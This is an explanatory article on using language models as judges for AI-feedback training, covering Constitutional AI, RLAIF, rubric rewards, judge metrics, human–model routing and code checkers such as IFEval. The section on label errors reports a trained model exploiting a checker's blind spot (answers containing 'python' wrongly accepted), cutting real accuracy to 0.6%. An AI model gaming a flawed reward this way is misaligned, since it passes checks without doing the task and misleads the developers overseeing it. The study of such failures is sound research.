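# Which tasks suit AI-feedback scoring: format checks, fact checks and the limits of automated labels

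## How a model's judgement becomes a training label

AI feedback consists of scores and preferences that a language model produces and that developers use to train or evaluate a model. The scoring model is called the judge. It can be larger than the model being trained, the same size, or an identical copy.

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. An ordinary program can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known solution, but most requests have no such solution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers and mark the better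 one, typically tens of thousands of times. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more as of 2026, and the price of a model's label at under a cent.

Using a model for this job dates from December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels of harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers. In the second, a model acting as judge picked the better of two answers according to a principle drawn at random. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which the team combined for training with 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness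 made by people.

### One request, from two answers to an updated model

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a customer writes that an order is several days late and asks for an update. The model produces two answers. Answer A apologises and promises to sort things out quickly, while answer B says roughly "stuff happens". The judge receives the request, both answers and a description of a good reply (courteous, clear, concise, helpful), and picks A.

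To turn that pick into data, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) builds the judge's prompt from four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the request with its two answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". It then takes the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. Judges tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, so the paper runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. If answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.7 when second, the preference label is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

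Bai and colleagues found that using the judge's probabilities as soft labels worked much better than rounding them to 1 and 0. The probabilities reflect the judge's confidence, which was reasonably accurate on their test questions. It was no longer so accurate when the judge reasoned in writing before answering, because the reasoning usually committed it to one side and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. For those labels, the team got its best results by forcing every probability into the range from 40 to 60 per cent.

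Next comes the reward model, a language model that developers train on the preference labels until it can give any single answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and preferences is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model fits a label of 0.8 best when its score for answer A exceeds its score for answer B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns which features are associated with winning answers, and it can then score answers that no judge has compared.

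In the last step the model in training answers a fresh batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards what scored well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference version of itself. The updated model apologises more and shrugs less. By this point the judge has left the scene, and only the reward model's imitation of it still has any influence. (A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains straight on the preference labels.)

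### The shorter route

The reward model can become less reliable as training proceeds, because it learned from answers written by an early version of the model and newer answers look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues mainly compared AI labels with human ones, but they also tried a direct method that leaves out the reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and that rating is the reward.

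The direct version also uses the judge's probabilities for each score instead of a single digit. If the judge puts 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the weighted score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. This is rescaled to a range from −1 to 1, giving roughly 0.36, which is used for training. On a summarisation task with the same small judge for both versions, human raters preferred the direct version's summaries to those of the reward-model version 60% of the time. The paper attributes this to fresher scores and to not training a reward model to imitate the judge, but it does not separate the two causes.

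However, the judge has to run on every answer throughout training, whereas on the longer route it labels a dataset once. This is no obstacle for a small experiment. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a 50-step training run whose judge cost about $12. The expense becomes a bigger problem in large runs with long answers and many criteria to check in each.

### Comparisons, scores and yes/no verdicts

A pairwise comparison records only which answer is better. Neither answer to the customer with the late parcel says where the parcel is, but the label shows only that answer A won. The label would be the same if answer A were excellent. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a comparison combines every criterion into one verdict and so hides which parts of an answer were right. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from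 Evidence* (2026) notes that a comparison is also awkward to use as a direct reward, because a win over one particular answer is not a score.

A single score, such as the rating from 1 to 10, rates an answer without comparing it to another, but its scale is a weakness. The textbook warns that human raters give inconsistent scores to similar answers, which makes a reward model trained on those scores worse. Using one judge removes the disagreement between raters but doesn't define what a 7 means.

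The remaining option is to ask about one requirement at a time. In the set-up that Xie and colleagues study, the judge gets the request, one answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no. A list of such criteria is a rubric, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. An invented rubric for the late parcel might read:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | 2 | yes | yes |
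| Apologises for the delay | 1 | yes | no |
| Gives the order's current status | 3 | no | no |
| Share of weight earned | | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Answer A still scores higher, so the rubric also yields a preference label, but nobody can recover the rows from that label. Training on these rewards also gives a model an incentive to look up the parcel. The $12 run in *Autorubric* used rewards of this kind on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-written yes/no criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then slipped back.

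However, some questions in a yes/no format have no clear yes/no answer. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item, "exactly five distinct artifacts", requires only counting. Another, that the answer "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery", is a matter of opinion, but the rubric tags both as hard rules and the judge will answer yes or no to each.

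### The rule of thumb

Developers often use models for frequent checks with clear answers, such as format compliance and factuality, and leave the rest to people. *Foundations of Large Language Models* similarly describes AI feedback as suited to well-defined tasks with objective measures of performance, and human feedback as better where values or subtle context are involved.

The case for "frequent" rests mostly on the price gap, but there is some direct evidence for "clear answers". Xie and colleagues checked 600 yes/no verdicts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against human judgement. The two agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, weighted by importance. As the rule predicts, disagreements clustered in soft criteria such as completeness and clarity, and were less common in factual or constraint-following ones. The audit was small, though, and the team had deliberately generated many of the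 answers to satisfy either the whole rubric or very little of it, which made them easy to judge.

A question doesn't strictly need a clear answer for AI feedback on it to be useful. Constitutional AI asked the judge model what a wise and friendly person would say, which is far more open to interpretation than a format check, and people still judged the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels. A clear answer also may not be enough, because a model can often get a question wrong even when its answer is indisputable.

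The error rate alone understates how much a judge model's errors matter. Lambert describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, and model-generated preference data as low-noise and high-bias. People make scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out over a large dataset. But a judge that misreads a certain kind of answer is likely to misread it every time, and the model trained on its labels learns the same mistake. Developers therefore need to measure both how often a judge is wrong and in which direction.

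### Measuring a judge

Testing a judge means running it on answers for which people have already decided the correct verdict, called the gold label. For example, a test might have 1,000 answers to prompts that forbid naming a brand. If 100 of the answers name one, the base rate of violations is 10%.

| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
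| Gold label: no violation | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, which here is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. A judge that never flagged anything would score higher, at 90%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's success rates on violations and on clean answers. A judge that catches 80 of 100 violations (80%) and passes 810 of 900 clean answers (90%) scores 85%. A judge that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as random guessing, even though it is right on 90% of all answers.

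F1 on violations combines precision, the share of flags that were right (80/170, or 47%), and recall, the share of violations the judge caught (80%). It is their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower figure, and here it equals 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 90 + 20) = 0.59. The calculation leaves out the 810 correctly passed answers. F1 on passes is 0.94 for the same judge, so a reader of a published F1 needs to know which class it describes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), for example, reports F1 for passes. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, here 0.76.

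Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge flags 17% of answers, and the gold labels mark 10% as violations. Two independent raters with those rates would agree on a violation in 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017 of cases and on a pass in 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.747, for a total of 0.764. The observed agreement is 0.89. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53.

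The next example uses the same judge, with the same 80% and 90% success rates, and changes only the test set, so that half of the answers break the instruction.

| Measure | 100 violations in 1,000 | 500 violations in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| F1 on violations | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same, which is the main reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing between judges. Their other argument concerns using a judge to compare two models. Suppose one model names brands in 10% of its answers and another in 20%. With the judge above, the measured rates would be 17% and 24%, so the gap would shrink from ten points to seven. The shrinkage factor, 0.7, is the share of violations caught minus the share of clean answers wrongly flagged, and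 balanced accuracy is the same quantity on a different scale. In 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates from 0 to 100%, so those percentages may not hold for realistic judges.

Collot and colleagues focus on comparing models, but training also requires knowing which kind of error a judge makes. A missed violation rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas a false alarm punishes a good answer, and a single average does not distinguish between them. It makes sense to report both error rates alongside the average, as *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* does. Plain accuracy is enough for pairwise judging, because the order of the answers is arbitrary and the two possible verdicts are about equally common.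 For judges that rank several answers or models, the usual measure is Kendall correlation, which measures agreement between two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

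## Deciding which checks to give to a model

The rule of thumb asks only whether a check is frequent and has a clear answer. It leaves out whether the judge can see the evidence, whether it can do the work, and whether a program would do the work better. A fuller version has five questions:

1. Would informed people agree on the answer?
2. Does the judge have the evidence?
3. Can the judge carry out the operation, such as counting?
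4. Could a code checker (an ordinary program) do it instead?
5. How many checks does the job need, and what does an error cost?

Agreement comes first because without it there is no gold label for measuring how often the judge is wrong. "Informed" people are those who have read the request and know the subject. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, and gives two poems about an optimistic goldfish as an example. A judge will pick one of the poems, but the choice is a matter of taste.

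In the late parcel example from the previous section, a judge can tell whether a reply states the order's status, but it can't tell whether the status is right unless the prompt includes the order record. Without the record, it will still return a yes or no. The problem grows as the model in training improves, because its mistakes become harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, describes a judge that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger.

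Some checks, such as word counts, also need an exact procedure, and a judge that only reads the text can only estimate the result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how such estimates affect training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, each with three tests that a correct program must pass. Normally a computer runs the tests, but in two further training runs a judge read the program and predicted which tests it would pass.

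| Source of the reward | Best score on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 |

Whether a program passes a test is an objective question, and both judges were given the program and the tests. Even so, the model trained with the smaller judge missed almost half of the possible improvement. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

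The easy answer to the fourth question here is to run the tests. Code gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it checks only what its author thought to include. According to Gupta and Joshi, on a standard set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Such programs mostly fail because of notation, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". This suggests running the program first and using a model judge only on the answers it rejects. One system in the review does this with a small model, which improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%.

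Code is much less useful for checking requirements about meaning. A program that checks for an apology by searching for the word "sorry" would pass a reply reading "sorry, not our problem".

Volume can make human checking too expensive. Checking just one answer to every prompt in the $12 training run from the previous section takes about 3,000 verdicts, which would cost about $3,000 at a dollar each, and training needs many answers per prompt. Human labels make more sense for a fixed test set of a few hundred answers, because people only have to label it once and any error in it distorts every later comparison. Some errors are also too harmful to leave to a model at any volume. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

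### Agreement among people and ease for a model

If people agree on a check, it probably has a right answer, but a model may not be able to find it. Models succeed on some checks and fail on others, both where people agree and where they disagree.

| | Easy for a judge | Hard for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | Does the reply apologise? | Does the program pass its tests? |
| People often disagree | Which summary of this post is better? | Will this best man's speech amuse the guests? |

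In the bottom row, where there may be no right answer, "easy" instead means that the judge matches a person's choice about as often as another person would. Summaries meet that standard, according to the evidence below. The wedding speech probably doesn't, because the guests will differ and the judge knows nothing about them.

The rule of thumb works for apologies and wedding speeches but fails for the other two kinds of task. Following it means giving program tests and word counts to a model judge that may get them wrong, and having people compare summaries when a model judge would do about as well.

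### What more labels can fix

AI labels are cheap enough for a developer to buy in large numbers, but quantity can make up for only some kinds of error in the labels.

Suppose a share p of people prefer replies that apologise, and each label has a probability e of flipping at random to the wrong answer. The share of labels that favour apologies is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

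If a fraction e of the labels flip at random, and e is less than half, the majority preference stays the same but its distance from an even split is multiplied by (1 − 2e). For example, if 55% of people prefer an apology and 20% of labels flip, 53% of labels will favour the apology, which is three points above an even split instead of five.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Near an even split, the standard error of a share (its typical sampling error) is about 0.5/√n for n labels. A developer needs 400 labels for a five-point lead to be twice the standard error, and 1,111 labels, or 2.78 times as many, for a three-point lead. In general, a label error rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)².

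| Labels flipped at random | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.56 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

The multiplier is higher when people mostly agree, but those cases need few labels to begin with. If 90% of people prefer the apology, a 20% flip rate raises the number of labels needed roughly sixfold, from two or three to about thirteen.

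Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a matching result for direct preference optimisation, the method that trains straight on preference labels. They bounded how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, and the bound is proportional to

(1/(1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Holding the bound steady again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The proof assumes a simplified model and a training formula that corrects for a known flip rate.

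These multipliers are small compared with the price gap. Human labels cost about a hundred times as much as AI labels, so AI labels could be flipped 45% of the time before error-free human labels became better value. If judges made only random errors, you could decide most cases on price.

However, judges also make consistent errors, which extra labels don't correct. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two replies 55% of the time, while a judge biased toward longer replies picks the shorter one only 45% of the time. With 400 labels, the developer's estimate is 45%, give or take five points. With 40,000 labels, the margin shrinks to half a point, but the estimate is still 45%.

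Adding more judges doesn't help much if they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Asking one judge repeatedly may do no better. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled lines of reasoning from the same judge, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness in the sampling.

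Training experiments show the same contrast. Plesner and colleagues also deliberately corrupted their test results, reversing all the results for a batch of answers to one prompt with a fixed probability. At 20%, the trained model's average score was within one point of training on clean results, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points. At 30%, the score was about two points lower than with clean results, and from 40% upwards it fell substantially. This tolerance makes sense because a reversed batch pushes the model in the opposite direction to a clean one, so the average push shrinks by the same factor of (1 − 2e). Reversing results for individual answers did more damage, with a best score of 0.864 at a rate of 10%, compared with 0.891 for whole batches.

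The team drew new errors every time a prompt came up, so the checker had no persistent blind spot. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi built such blind spots into the checker for a simple arithmetic task. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. They warn that a checker's overall error rate poorly predicts outcomes like this one.

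Yes/no verdicts often have unequal error rates. When they do, the shrinkage factor from the previous section (0.7 for the brand-name judge) replaces (1 − 2e). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, for random errors, learning slows as this factor falls, stops when it reaches zero and reverses when it is negative. The type of error also matters somewhat. In coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, with the factor held at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

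### The 2023 comparison of AI and human labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could replace human labellers entirely. They used PaLM 2, a family of Google models now several generations old. For each of three tasks, they measured how often the judge agreed with people, then trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels.

| Task | Judge's agreement with people | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels |
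|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 78.0% | beat the starting model 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | beat the starting model 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% of replies harmless | 76% |

All the results come from human raters. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and when raters compared the two trained models directly, they had no clear preference on either task.

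The judge was probably not far behind a second person at comparing summaries. Its 78% agreement with the human labels is slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset, but that 78% is inflated because the team had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident.

None of the three tasks has a clear answer as the rule of thumb means it, yet AI labels did at least as well as human ones on all of them. Agreement with people was also a poor guide to the outcome. The judge disagreed with people on more than a quarter of harmlessness pairs, but its labels produced the more harmless model. People may have been wrong in some of those cases. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately on every task (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, for example), but the final models were no worse.

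Agreement depended heavily on the size of the judge. On summaries, it fell from 78.0% with the largest version of PaLM 2 to 73.8% with a smaller one and 62.7% with the smallest. When the team swapped the two summaries in each pair, the smallest judge chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. This suggests the smallest judge was often choosing by position rather than content.

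The team estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement. The model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone.

Which checks to give to a model is still partly an open question. Lambert writes in the chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic results, but that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert advises trying AI feedback first and expecting to add human labels as a project grows.

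### Sending each item to a person or a model

Lee and colleagues added the two sets of labels together without asking which pairs needed a human label. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides, for every pair of answers in a dataset, whether to use a human label or a model's.

They first built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each labeled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. This let them assemble many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels for the same data. In one mixture, people might label most of the long prompts, and in another, most of the pairs with very similar answers. The team trained reward models on these mixtures and tested them on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

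Those scores became training data for a much simpler model, the performance predictor. Miranda (2024), in a blog post also titled *Hybrid preferences*, describes it as a quadratic regression. It predicts the RewardBench score from counts, such as the number of pairs with a certain prompt length that are sent to human annotators. The squared terms allow the benefit of human labels to level off or decline as their number grows. The predictor takes almost no time to run, so the system can simulate many mixtures without training a reward model on each, and keep the one with the highest predicted score.

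The predictor estimates the value of a whole mixture of human and GPT-4 labels, rather than the chance that GPT-4 has mislabelled a particular pair. How much a human label counts depends on how much better it makes the resulting reward model than GPT-4's label would have.

The chosen mixtures beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7–13% on RewardBench. On MultiPref, a mixture with human labels for about 37% of the pairs outperformed human labels for all of them. The predictor also worked on three preference datasets that it was not trained on. When the reward model had to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, the mixture's advantage was only 2–3%. That figure may be the better guide to practical value, because the system had chosen its mixtures specifically to score well on RewardBench.

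Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate difficulty. These were prompts with a moderate safety concern, which might cause some discomfort without being plainly dangerous, and prompts of moderate complexity, measured by things like the number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests this is because simple prompts don't need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model.

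The finding on constraints doesn't necessarily count against giving format checks to a model, because GPT-4 was choosing the better of two whole answers and had to weigh every constraint at once. A rubric would split the same request into separate yes/no questions, some of which code could answer. The 37% is also GPT-4's result, and a current judge's would probably be different. The general pattern, that people are most useful in the middle of the range, seems more likely to hold for newer judges.

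In *RLTHF* (2025), a model labels everything, and a reward model is trained on those labels. Its scores are used to find the labels likely to be wrong, and people correct only those. The paper reports accuracy comparable to full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reuses human labels by showing the judge, as examples, human-labelled pairs similar to the one it is judging.

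*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) comes from an e-commerce business that labels items according to written rules. The router sends each item to a model for a quick answer, to a model for a slower answer with written reasoning, or to human review where both are unreliable. The paper treats the reviewers as correct, although it acknowledges that they can be inconsistent on subjective rules. Routing doesn't fix a check that fails the first question.

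*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that any system that decides whether a model or a person should do a check must choose using only what it knows before anyone labels the item. Disagreement among people would be a very good reason to ask a person, but measuring it requires asking several people first.

### Calling a stronger judge only when needed

The same idea works with a fast model and a slow one. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) start with a small reward model that compares two answers quickly. Their strong judge, DeepSeek-R1, is a far larger model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. It is more accurate but too slow to check every answer during training.

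The system has to detect when the small model can't judge a pair reliably. Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. People may disagree about which answer is better, in which case a better judge would add little. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case a judge with wider knowledge can help. The system therefore measures only the second kind, using a number that starts at 1 and rises as a pair gets further from the training data. It calls the strong judge whenever the number passes a threshold.

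The team compared this with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of pairs sent to the strong judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty captured most of the gain from using the strong judge on every pair, with fewer than half the calls. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls understates the running time. But choosing by uncertainty was still more accurate in about the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1% in 541 seconds. On a harder benchmark, the reward model alone scored 68.0%. Sending 44.1% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 81.9% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty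 and to 77.1% when they were chosen at random.

The benefit shrank when the team used the system to train a model. On a test of difficult open-ended requests, the model trained with the small reward model alone had a win rate of 28.1%. Sending 18.3% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, to the strong judge raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar share chosen at random gave 28.5%.

Safety questions were an exception in the RewardBench results. With 42.5% of pairs going to the stronger judge, choosing them by uncertainty raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while choosing them at random raised it to 91.6%. Apparently the reward model made many of its safety mistakes on pairs where its uncertainty was low. Routing by uncertainty can't catch such errors, and a consistent bias is likely to produce them. It would be sensible to send a small random sample to the stronger judge as well,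 or to people. Xu and colleagues suggest that people could also judge the most uncertain pairs.

### Ten everyday checks

The table below applies the five questions to ten common checks. It assumes a training run with many thousands of answers. For a small test set, people could do any check that code can't.

| Check | Do people agree? | Does the judge have the evidence? | Can the judge do it? | Can code do it? | Cost of an error | Best choice |
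|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 200 words | Yes | Yes | Unreliably | Yes | Low | Code |
| Program passes its tests | Yes | Yes | Unreliably | Yes | Low | Code |
| Final answer matches the answer key | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Low | Code, then a judge for rejected answers |
| Reply apologises for the delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low | Judge |
| Reply gives the correct order status | Yes | Only with the order record | Yes | Partly | Medium | Judge, with the record in the prompt |
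| Summary adds nothing to its source | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | Medium | Judge, with people checking a sample |
| Date of a recent event is right | Yes | Only with a search | Mostly, once it has a source | No | Medium | Judge with a search tool |
| Better of two summaries | Often | Yes | About as well as a person | No | Low | Judge |
| Better of two poems | No | Yes | No right answer to find | No | Low | People from the intended audience |
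| Medical advice is safe for this patient | Experts mostly do | Rarely | Uncertain | No | High | Medical experts |

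## Checking format and other explicit constraints

A single request often mixes requirements that suit code with others that need a judge. Suppose a company uses a model to draft performance reviews from managers' notes, with this instruction:

> Write the review as a JSON object with the keys "strengths", "growth_areas" and "overall". Use at most 200 words. Describe two projects from the notes. Keep the tone constructive.

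JSON is a text format that labels each piece of data so programs can read it. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested judges on a longer version of this request.

As with the rubric for the late parcel, a developer can split the instruction into individual constraints and then pick a checker for each.

### Splitting up one request

| Constraint | Checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON object | Code | A standard program reads the draft or fails to |
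| Exactly the three keys | Code | This only means comparing two sets of names |
| At most 200 words | Code | A program counts exactly |
| Two projects from the notes | Judge, with the notes in the prompt | The draft may describe a project in other words |
| Constructive tone | Judge, with people checking a sample | People mostly agree, but no simple program can test it |
| Fair to the employee | The manager | The notes are incomplete, and an error could cost someone a promotion |

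Fairness isn't in the instruction, but the manager should still read the review before it goes into anyone's file.

Here is a draft for an invented employee, whose notes list two projects, a payroll migration and a new onboarding guide:

```json
{
  "strengths": "Dana led the payroll migration, which finished two weeks early, and helped on several other projects.",
  "growth_areas": "Dana's status reports often arrive late. A fixed weekly slot would help.",
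  "overall": "A strong half-year."
}
```

A short Python function can check the first three constraints:

```python
import json

def check_review(text):
    try:
        review = json.loads(text)
    except ValueError:
        review = None
    if not isinstance(review, dict):
        return {"json": False, "keys": False, "length": False}
    words = " ".join(str(v) for v in review.values()).split()
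    return {
        "json": True,
        "keys": set(review) == {"strengths", "growth_areas", "overall"},
        "length": len(words) <= 200,
    }
```

The function parses the draft as a JSON object. If parsing fails, the draft fails all three checks. Otherwise, the function compares the keys with the required ones, joins the text of the fields and counts the words by splitting at spaces. This draft has 31 words and passes all three checks.

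A word count depends on what the developer chooses to count. Splitting the raw draft at spaces gives 36 words instead of 31, because the three keys and the two curly brackets count as words. Near the limit, that choice determines whether a draft passes. The developer must also decide whether to accept drafts that put the JSON in a code block, with a line of backticks above and below it. The function above rejects them, which is right if a personnel system will read the output directly but too strict if another program removes the backticks first.

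The judge checks the projects and the tone separately. The prompt for the projects contains the notes, the draft and the question "Does the draft describe at least two projects from the notes?" The right answer is no, because "several other projects" doesn't describe the onboarding guide. For the tone, people first need to agree on what "constructive" means, for example that every criticism comes with a practical suggestion. The draft criticises Dana's late reports and suggests a fixed weekly slot, so it passes the tone check. Overall, the draft meets four of the five written constraints, which gives it a score of 0.8 with equal weights.

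Rewording an instruction can let code check a constraint instead of the judge. Shergadwala used a prompt that required project examples word for word, so a program could search for them. But the search would also accept a review saying that Dana had nothing to do with the payroll migration.

### Code checkers and their limits

The best-known code checkers come from IFEval, a test that Google researchers introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It covers 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others forbid commas or require a keyword, JSON output or a specific closing phrase. The researchers added one to three of these instructions to ordinary requests, used a model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the results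 by hand to produce 541 prompts.

The checkers sometimes rejected answers that a person would accept. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" might put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text would break an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which allows three changes to the answer: removing the bold and italic marks, dropping the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and dropping the last line. Every combination of these changes is checked, including no change, and the answer passes if any of the eight resulting versions passes.

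Loose scoring makes the opposite mistake more likely: passing an answer that breaks the instruction. If the limit is 200 words, a 205-word answer passes once its eight-word opening line is dropped. The team therefore reported both scores. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. The scores differed by 2.4 points even though both checkers were deterministic programs.

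IFBench extends the method to 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking function. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as a newer and harder test. Developers also train models on code-checked constraints, as a later section explains.

However, adding more types doesn't help with requirements about meaning. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check simple rules and a judge to check constraints on meaning and on business or legal content.

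Code also has trouble with constraints that apply to only part of an answer. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ten titles of at most eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles, which might be in a numbered list, in bold or after an introductory sentence. Another example is an instruction to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling. A program can find the bold words but can't tell which adjectives express feelings.

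Conditional instructions are difficult for a similar reason. Suppose a model must describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Code can identify the language, but something else has to decide whether the painting shows an animal. Shergadwala left conditional instructions out of the experiment because a judge that sees only the output can't tell whether the model rightly skipped a step or forgot it.

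In many of these cases, a model can find the relevant passage and a program can do the counting. In *ScopeIF* (2026), a model writes the function that checks a constraint and extracts the text to be checked. The function must use word and sentence counters written by people, so that every check counts the same way, unless the constraint specifies another method. The extracted text must be a continuous, unaltered piece of the answer, because even a small correction could change the count. A program can also confirm that the extracted text appears in the answer, which catches invented text but not a wrongly chosen passage.

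Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, divided the work the same way to prepare training data for a specialised judge. One model found the passages that a length limit applied to, a Python script measured them, and a second model revised its verdicts using the measurements. When the team trained the judge without this step, the average of its F1 scores on passes and violations fell from 0.895 to 0.825 on a test whose gold labels came from code. Leaving out any other single filtering step lowered the score less.

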